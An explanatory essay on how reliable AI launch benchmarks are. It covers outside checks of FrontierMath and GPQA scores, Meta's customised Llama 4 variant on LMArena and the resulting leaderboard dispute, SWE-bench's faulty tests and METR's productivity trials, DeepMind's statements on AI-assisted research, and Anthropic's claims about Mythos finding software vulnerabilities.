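Every reported score was within one standard error of Epoch's, so none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. The developers reported the other seven scores, six of which were higher than Epoch's. On average the seven were 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of about one point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An average exaggeration of more than about three points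 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

This is good evidence that launch scores are often accurate for the test in question. But it covers only one test, GPQA, where a gap like o3's was unlikely. Answering a multiple-choice question takes much less computing than solving a research problem in mathematics, and depends less on tools. Epoch also chose models that it could run itself, which excluded unreleased previews. And because the GPQA questions are public, contamination could raise the developer's score and Epoch's by the same amount. The agreement between the scores shows that other people can reproduce them, but not that the models are as good at science as the scores suggest.

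### FrontierMath after o3

Even the lower score for o3 was higher than some of the people behind FrontierMath had expected. One contributor recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) having expected models to stay below 5% on the main set for years. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which was publicly available, had reached 24.83% in Epoch's tests by September 2025. About nine months after OpenAI announced its score for o3, the public therefore had a model that roughly matched that score. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50%.

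Epoch originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors, but a 2026 audit that used AI to look for mistakes found errors in 42%. In June Epoch released a new version that corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Both of o3's scores came from the faulty version, so both probably understated its ability. The errors would help explain the gap between the two scores only if they were more common among the problems Epoch had added.

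They may also have made progress look closer to a limit than it was. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of the problems however many times it ran them. It projected that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, and that June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set on the corrected version. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a new record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. Corrections to the test account for some of the rise since o3, but AI mathematics was progressing much faster than Epoch's 10% result might have suggested.

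It is still hard to tell exactly what score OpenAI is claiming at launch, even when outside tests support it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, missing about one problem. The same announcement gave Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from ARC Prize. Fortune (2026) found that the draft OpenAI had sent to journalists put that score at 98.6%, and that a later version of the post put it at 99.99%. In another comparison in the post, the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% the next day. OpenAI said it always checked its results before publication and that changes between draft and final version were normal. ARC Prize's own test of Astra gave 99.9%, though only with a particularly powerful set-up.

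## Choosing the best of many versions: Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

OpenAI ran its own test of the o3 preview, whereas the best-known score for Llama 4, a family of models Meta released in April 2025, came from an outside organisation and was based on votes from the public. However, Meta had not released the version that received this score.

The organisation, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a Berkeley research project, and was called LMArena in 2025. A visitor to its website types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor then picks the better answer, calls it a tie or rejects both, and sees the models' names only after voting.

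Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a single rating R and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning only 51%. A program calculates the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one, and two models that haven't been matched against each other can still be compared if they have opponents in common.

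This method has two advantages over a launch benchmark. Voters write new prompts every day, which makes contamination harder, and they can't favour a famous name. But they vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one. In 2025 developers could also test unreleased versions under code names and then decide which one to release.

### The two versions of Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a mid-sized model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said "an experimental chat version" of it had a rating of 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers found in Meta's documentation that the company had optimised this version "for conversationality" and released a different one.

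LMArena then tested the released Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 32nd by 12 April. The fall in rank exaggerates the difference, because many of the models in between had nearly the same rating. Some rankings were also odd, with the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups, in which the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In LMArena's "style control" ranking, which adjusts statistically for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version came fifth instead of second. By this measure, presentation accounted for part of its success but not most of it.

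A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because services had not yet set the models up properly. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences, and promised to change its own policy. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the existing rules.

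Meta disclosed the substitution, but in a phrase that few readers noticed. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that received it.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is strong evidence because it came from a senior insider, but it doesn't show that every score was misleading. Epoch AI's result for the released Maverick on GPQA, a set of science questions, was within one standard error of Meta's. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* also places the model 15th of 101 at the time of its release on an index that combines many benchmarks,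 which is respectable but well short of second best in the world.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks after the launch, a group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) that the problem went beyond Meta. They analysed 2 million match-ups involving 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised and had its own models on the leaderboard, which the paper acknowledges.

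To find unreleased versions, the group collected 5,800 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Including LMArena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker. The period also coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4. In its reply, LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures, but not the count of 27 Meta versions.

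The group also found that developers received very different amounts of data. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the site sends it. The group estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of match-ups on its busiest day, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. The organisers' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), introduced an algorithm for choosing match-ups efficiently, but Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the site was using it.

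Such data can help a developer prepare, because prompts recur. Of the prompts in the group's December 2024 sample, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, the group trained a small model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging instead of people. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

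The group also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing to voters, while LMArena listed 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its rating from old prompts even as the mix of prompts changes. Russian, for example, rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian and retired early would be rated too low.

### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

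Private testing can raise a published rating even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions with the same true rating, and each measured rating has a random error with standard error σ. By chance, some versions get more favorable voters, and the developer publishes the version with the highest measured rating.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that one version's error is below xσ. All 27 errors are below xσ with probability Φ(x)^27. Setting this to one half gives Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so the median of the largest error is about 1.95σ. The average is slightly higher, because very lucky results pull it up:

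E[largest error] = σ ∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)^26 dx ≈ 2.0σ,

where φ is the bell curve. The published rating is therefore about 2σ too high on average. The gain rises slowly with the number of versions, from 1.5σ for ten to 2.2σ for fifty. It is the same selection as filming many takes and keeping the best one, except that here the developer may not even know that the best result was luck.

The size of σ depends on the number of votes, n. Between two evenly matched models, the share of votes that one wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even split, one percentage point of votes corresponds to about 7 rating points, so σ is roughly 347/√n points.

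| Votes per version | σ, in rating points | Average gain from publishing the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 13 |
| 27,000 | 2 | 4 |

The formula leaves out ties and the uncertainty in opponents' ratings, but its margins are close to the leaderboard's. In September 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 with 27,189 votes and a margin of ±5 points, while the formula gives a 95% margin of ±4.

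A gain of 13 points means only about two extra votes in a hundred, but it can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Real developers test versions that differ, so luck accounts for less of the winner's lead. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 30 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, the winner will score about 61 points above the average version. About 59 of those points will reflect voters' real preference for that version. Luck will add less than 3 points, because the version that comes first is usually the one with the highest true rating.

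### LMArena's reply

The main dispute was over the size of this effect. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this number came from a spread the researchers had chosen, not from Arena data. That is correct, and a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a spread of about 65 points. LMArena ran its own simulation of 50 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes, and found a gain of about 11 points, compared with 14 from the formula above.

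The two simulations addressed different questions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, argues that choosing a version that really is better "is not a problem", because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder reported that Singh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that all versions are equally good. When they submitted two different versions of another Cohere model, the ratings were 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena is right that luck adds little after a few thousand votes. But a developer that can enter 27 versions still has an advantage over one that enters a single version, even if its models are no better on average. And selecting the best version helps users only if the developer releases that version, which Meta did not do.

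The evidence on the identical copies favours LMArena. LMArena pointed out that the paper omitted the margins of error, about ±27 for one copy and ±20 for the other. If those are 95% margins, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about one time in three. The experiment illustrates the kind of luck a developer can exploit by entering repeatedly, but it does not show that the site's measurements are faulty.

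The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena complained that the paper put their share of the data at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, whose makers share more than the finished model. Adding the paper's 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure. Even so, two companies received about as much data as all the open models together. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors.

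The paper also reported that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena rejected this claim too, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the effect on a real Arena rating is still unknown.

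Whether LMArena favoured large companies is harder to settle. LMArena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It also said that it had tested nine versions for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found no private versions from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew they could submit several. LMArena promised to say explicitly in future that developers may do so, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Neither side has published records of who asked for private tests and who was refused.

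### The rules and the leaderboard in 2026

LMArena (2025) revised its policy that May. It told all developers that they could test several versions, promised a public list of retired models, and began marking a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct well for luck, because a version's luck with earlier voters does not carry over to new ones. But if the old votes stay in the calculation, some of the gain remains. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, a 13-point gain from luck would shrink to about 8 points.

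The current rules, which Arena (2026) last updated in April, go further. Any model that a developer tested anonymously now gets a "preliminary" score, however few versions there were. A developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This rule would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard.

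Arena has not adopted the reform that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, which was to publish the score of every version tested. Developers may still test many versions, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want, so readers of the leaderboard don't know how many versions were tested.

Arena has become a large business. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* put Arena's value at $1.7 billion. Blind public voting limits how much a paying customer can influence a rating, but Arena decides which models to show more often and which results to publish.

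Arena also remains one of the two main rankings that the press follows. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found that Google led both in early November, while OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than with voters. 凤凰网 reported that in the week of 16 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. At that gap, the higher-ranked model would win about 53% of votes between the two. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511. Arena's rules do not require anyone to disclose whether Meta tested other versions first, or how many.

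## Coding scores and measured work in real software projects

Arena's voters choose whichever answer they prefer. Coding benchmarks apply a stricter standard, because a program either passes a set of tests or fails it. From 2024, AI developers regularly announced new models with a score on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and by early 2026 the best models solved about four-fifths of its problems. A software company might expect its programmers to finish their work much sooner with such a model. That follows only if the score is sound, the fixes that pass the tests are good enough to use, and using them saves time.

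### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind Devin's launch score, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. The grader then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. The tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. The tests in the other set passed on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its change passes all the tests. Epoch AI considers this realistic because the model starts with what a maintainer of the project would see.

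Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

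The evidence on faulty tests comes from 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail that the description leaves out | 35.5% | The tests look for a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that uses another name fails |
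| Tests check for extra work that the description leaves out | 18.8% | A programmer had fixed three bugs at once; the description covers one, and the tests check all three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model found difficult. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 that were not audited may contain more. Epoch AI has called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. That may be fair for comparing a weak model with a strong one, but 16% is a lot when comparing the highest-scoring models. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%.

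GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 percentage points to its score. For one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only the problem's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

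OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own GPT-5.2, and other researchers can check the faulty tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that about 30% of those problems were also broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken problems in one review, and engineers counted 249 in another. Some tests were too strict, which can make a score too low, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which can make a score too high.

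### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the version everyone uses. Maintainers care whether a change works and whether other programmers will be able to read it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared project maintainers' judgements with the benchmark's test results. In a study published in March (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes as they would review real ones. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written each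 fix.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, though on average they rated them about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Without the 68% baseline, a reader would have blamed the AI for every rejection, even though some were due to a maintainer's taste. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke a different part of the code or did not solve the reported problem.

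The benchmark can be too strict on a minority of its problems and too lenient on many others, so these results need not conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found that the tests were often too strict. METR also checked for overly strict tests by showing the maintainers 31 fixes that had failed. These covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for just one, though with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI had looked only at problems that o3 kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

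METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of passing a maintainer's review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and tries again, and better prompts might have solved many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the baseline too high. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI's work look better than it would in practice.

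The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Across successive models, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It was smaller when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap in 2025 but weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

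### METR's randomised trial of early 2025

A programmer can save time with a fix that no maintainer would accept if repairing it is faster than writing a new one, and can lose time on an acceptable fix if checking it takes too long. Researchers have to time people at work to find out which happens more often.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), conducted for METR, studied 16 programmers working on real software projects with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Those tools are several generations old, so the result is now historical, but the study's design is still one of the most careful in the field.

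The programmers worked on open-source projects that averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had five years' experience with their project and had made 1,500 changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, usually by a simulated coin toss, whether AI was allowed on each task. If it was, the programmers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers reported how long each task took, including any corrections after review, and usually recorded their screens.

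The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks about equally difficult. Earlier studies had found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code or the number of changes, but those counts go up if AI writes longer code or people split a job into smaller pieces, even when nobody finishes sooner. Fixing the list of tasks in advance avoided this problem.

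Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The raw averages gave +34%. By the programmers' own forecasts, though, the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. After a correction for difficulty the result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The table sets this beside what people expected, and shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

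| | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds. Their misjudgment of AI's effect is the trial's best-supported finding. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, so AI may have slowed them only slightly, but the 20% time saving they believed they had made is far outside that interval.

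Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why it felt faster.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. They call this part of the analysis speculative because 16 programmers are too few to separate the causes.

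A common objection is that these programmers were not typical. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years may fix a bug in the time it takes to explain it to an AI. Becker and colleagues agree, and say that their result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment that they cite, programmers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. The two results can both be right, because the server was a small, self-contained program of a kind that is common in AI training data.

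The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Inexperience with the tool is therefore a weaker objection to the study than its limit on task length. METR asked the programmers to divide anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks, which left out the long jobs that a person might hand to an agent and come back to later.

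### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original 16 programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February but warned that they were unreliable.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
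| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out that it made no difference or cost some.

METR was mainly concerned about who had taken part and which tasks they had submitted. More programmers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by declining. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another said "my head's going to explode" and compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

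Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

METR's data weakly suggest this pattern. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% time saving on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The tasks people held back were probably more like those with the larger expected savings, so the trial likely understated the benefit.

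The measurements had also become less reliable. Programmers often did something else while an agent worked, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR thinks AI was probably saving these programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. People have both overstated and understated the result. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged, although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

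The programmers who refused gave up paid work, so their refusals are more convincing evidence that they value AI than a good rating in a survey would be. The refusals do not show that AI makes programmers faster, because those in the first trial also valued it and were wrong about their speed.

More recent figures come from software that tracks how teams work. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams, up to May 2026. Individual programmers' gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. In October, *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) also described human review as the next bottleneck. Tracking data cover far more people than METR could recruit, and more recent tools. But nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes at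 the same companies, such as tighter deadlines or less experienced staff, could explain some of the increase in bugs.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

AI companies use their own models to write software, and some of that software is used to build the next model. If AI made this work much faster, AI progress could speed up.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the same report said AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

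AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research much, because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes up a share f of the total time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster, a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster. The research as a whole then goes about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the figure would be only 1.4, because the researcher would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Any extra time spent checking the AI's code would reduce the gain further.

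In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks up to 18 November.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. AI's help could be a major factor in recent gains while the overall pace stays close to its earlier trend, for instance if each new advance takes more work than the last. The lab's situation may also have changed after October, though a few weeks is a short time for that.

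The setting probably affected the emphasis as well. The October finding appears in an assessment of risks from automated AI research, where a large speed-up would be a reason for concern, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview about a run of new models, where it would be good news. Each is a company's account of itself, not an independent measurement. The October finding deserves somewhat more weight because it comes from a formal assessment of the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu's remark gives no size for the effect.

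To measure how much AI has sped up a lab's progress, an outsider would need to know how fast the lab would have progressed without it. METR could estimate how fast its 16 programmers worked without AI in early 2025 because they were still willing to do half of their tasks that way. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September, which leaves little work done without AI for comparison.

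## Hacking ability: Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos and the UK government's tests

A model that can fix software can usually also find flaws in it, including ones an attacker could use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most outsiders therefore couldn't check the claim themselves, the way Epoch AI had with o3. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did have access, and its results supported an important part of Anthropic's claim.

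### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described Anthropic's own tests. They usually gave the model a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. These were their main examples:

| Software | What the model did | Limits that Anthropic disclosed |
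|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines remotely | The search took about 1,000 runs |
| FFmpeg, a widely used video program | Found a 16-year-old flaw | The flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack |
| An unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart | Found a flaw in how it handles memory | The model could not produce a working attack |
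| The Firefox browser | Produced 181 working attacks from known flaws | Firefox's next version had already fixed the flaws |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. All 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings, so a fairer price is several hundred dollars per finding. Few launch announcements report how many runs were made.

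The Firefox example is the best evidence of a sudden improvement because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried the same task and produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. In another of Anthropic's tests, both models tried to crash open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points, and Anthropic graded the worst crashes on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten programs and Opus 4.6 on none.

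Unknown flaws also make a good test because their descriptions cannot have been in the training data, which rules out one form of contamination. Many are also easy to confirm, because Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, which standard tools detect very reliably. A maintainer can therefore reproduce a reported fault without trusting Anthropic.

The public could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld the details so that attackers could not use them. For some of these flaws it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Readers can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. But they can't use the hash to tell how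 serious the flaw is, or how many other reports were wrong.

Anthropic relied on a sample to assess the thousands of flaws it had not yet disclosed. Security contractors it had hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that if the rest were similar, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. However, Anthropic sent the contractors the most serious reports first, so the sample was not random, and reports that the model rated lower might be less accurate.

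### How maintainers and security researchers responded

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". That description fits the examples, but not the Firefox comparison or the crash tests.

Some of the more sceptical responses came from companies with a commercial interest in security. Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, predicted "a sobering reality check" and called the model part of "the same old arms race". It also described Mythos Preview as specifically engineered for cybersecurity, while Anthropic says it did not train the model for these abilities, which came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Penligent, a security vendor, was more careful. It said the public evidence did not show that AI could break into every kind of system over the internet without seeing its code, but still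 considered that evidence the strongest made public so far that AI research into software flaws was advancing quickly.

Maintainers are better placed to judge because they have to decide whether a reported flaw is real and then fix it. FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the reported flaws in their next version. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, an online reading list, includes an account of using Mythos Preview to make Firefox more secure, with a note that April had brought more security bugs than the previous 15 months combined. It also lists a post by the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, with the more modest title "Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability". Neither case shows how many flaws the model would typically find, because Firefox is a far larger program than curl and an organised search with any good new tool would probably have raised its bug count.

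Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic added that people could no longer check and fix flaws as fast as AI found them, so the total probably includes some unconfirmed flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced access for about 150 more organisations, which let more people test the claims on their own software.

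Later evidence comes from outside the programme. In November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but did not say how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. Several other capable models were available by then.

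### How the UK institute measures hacking ability

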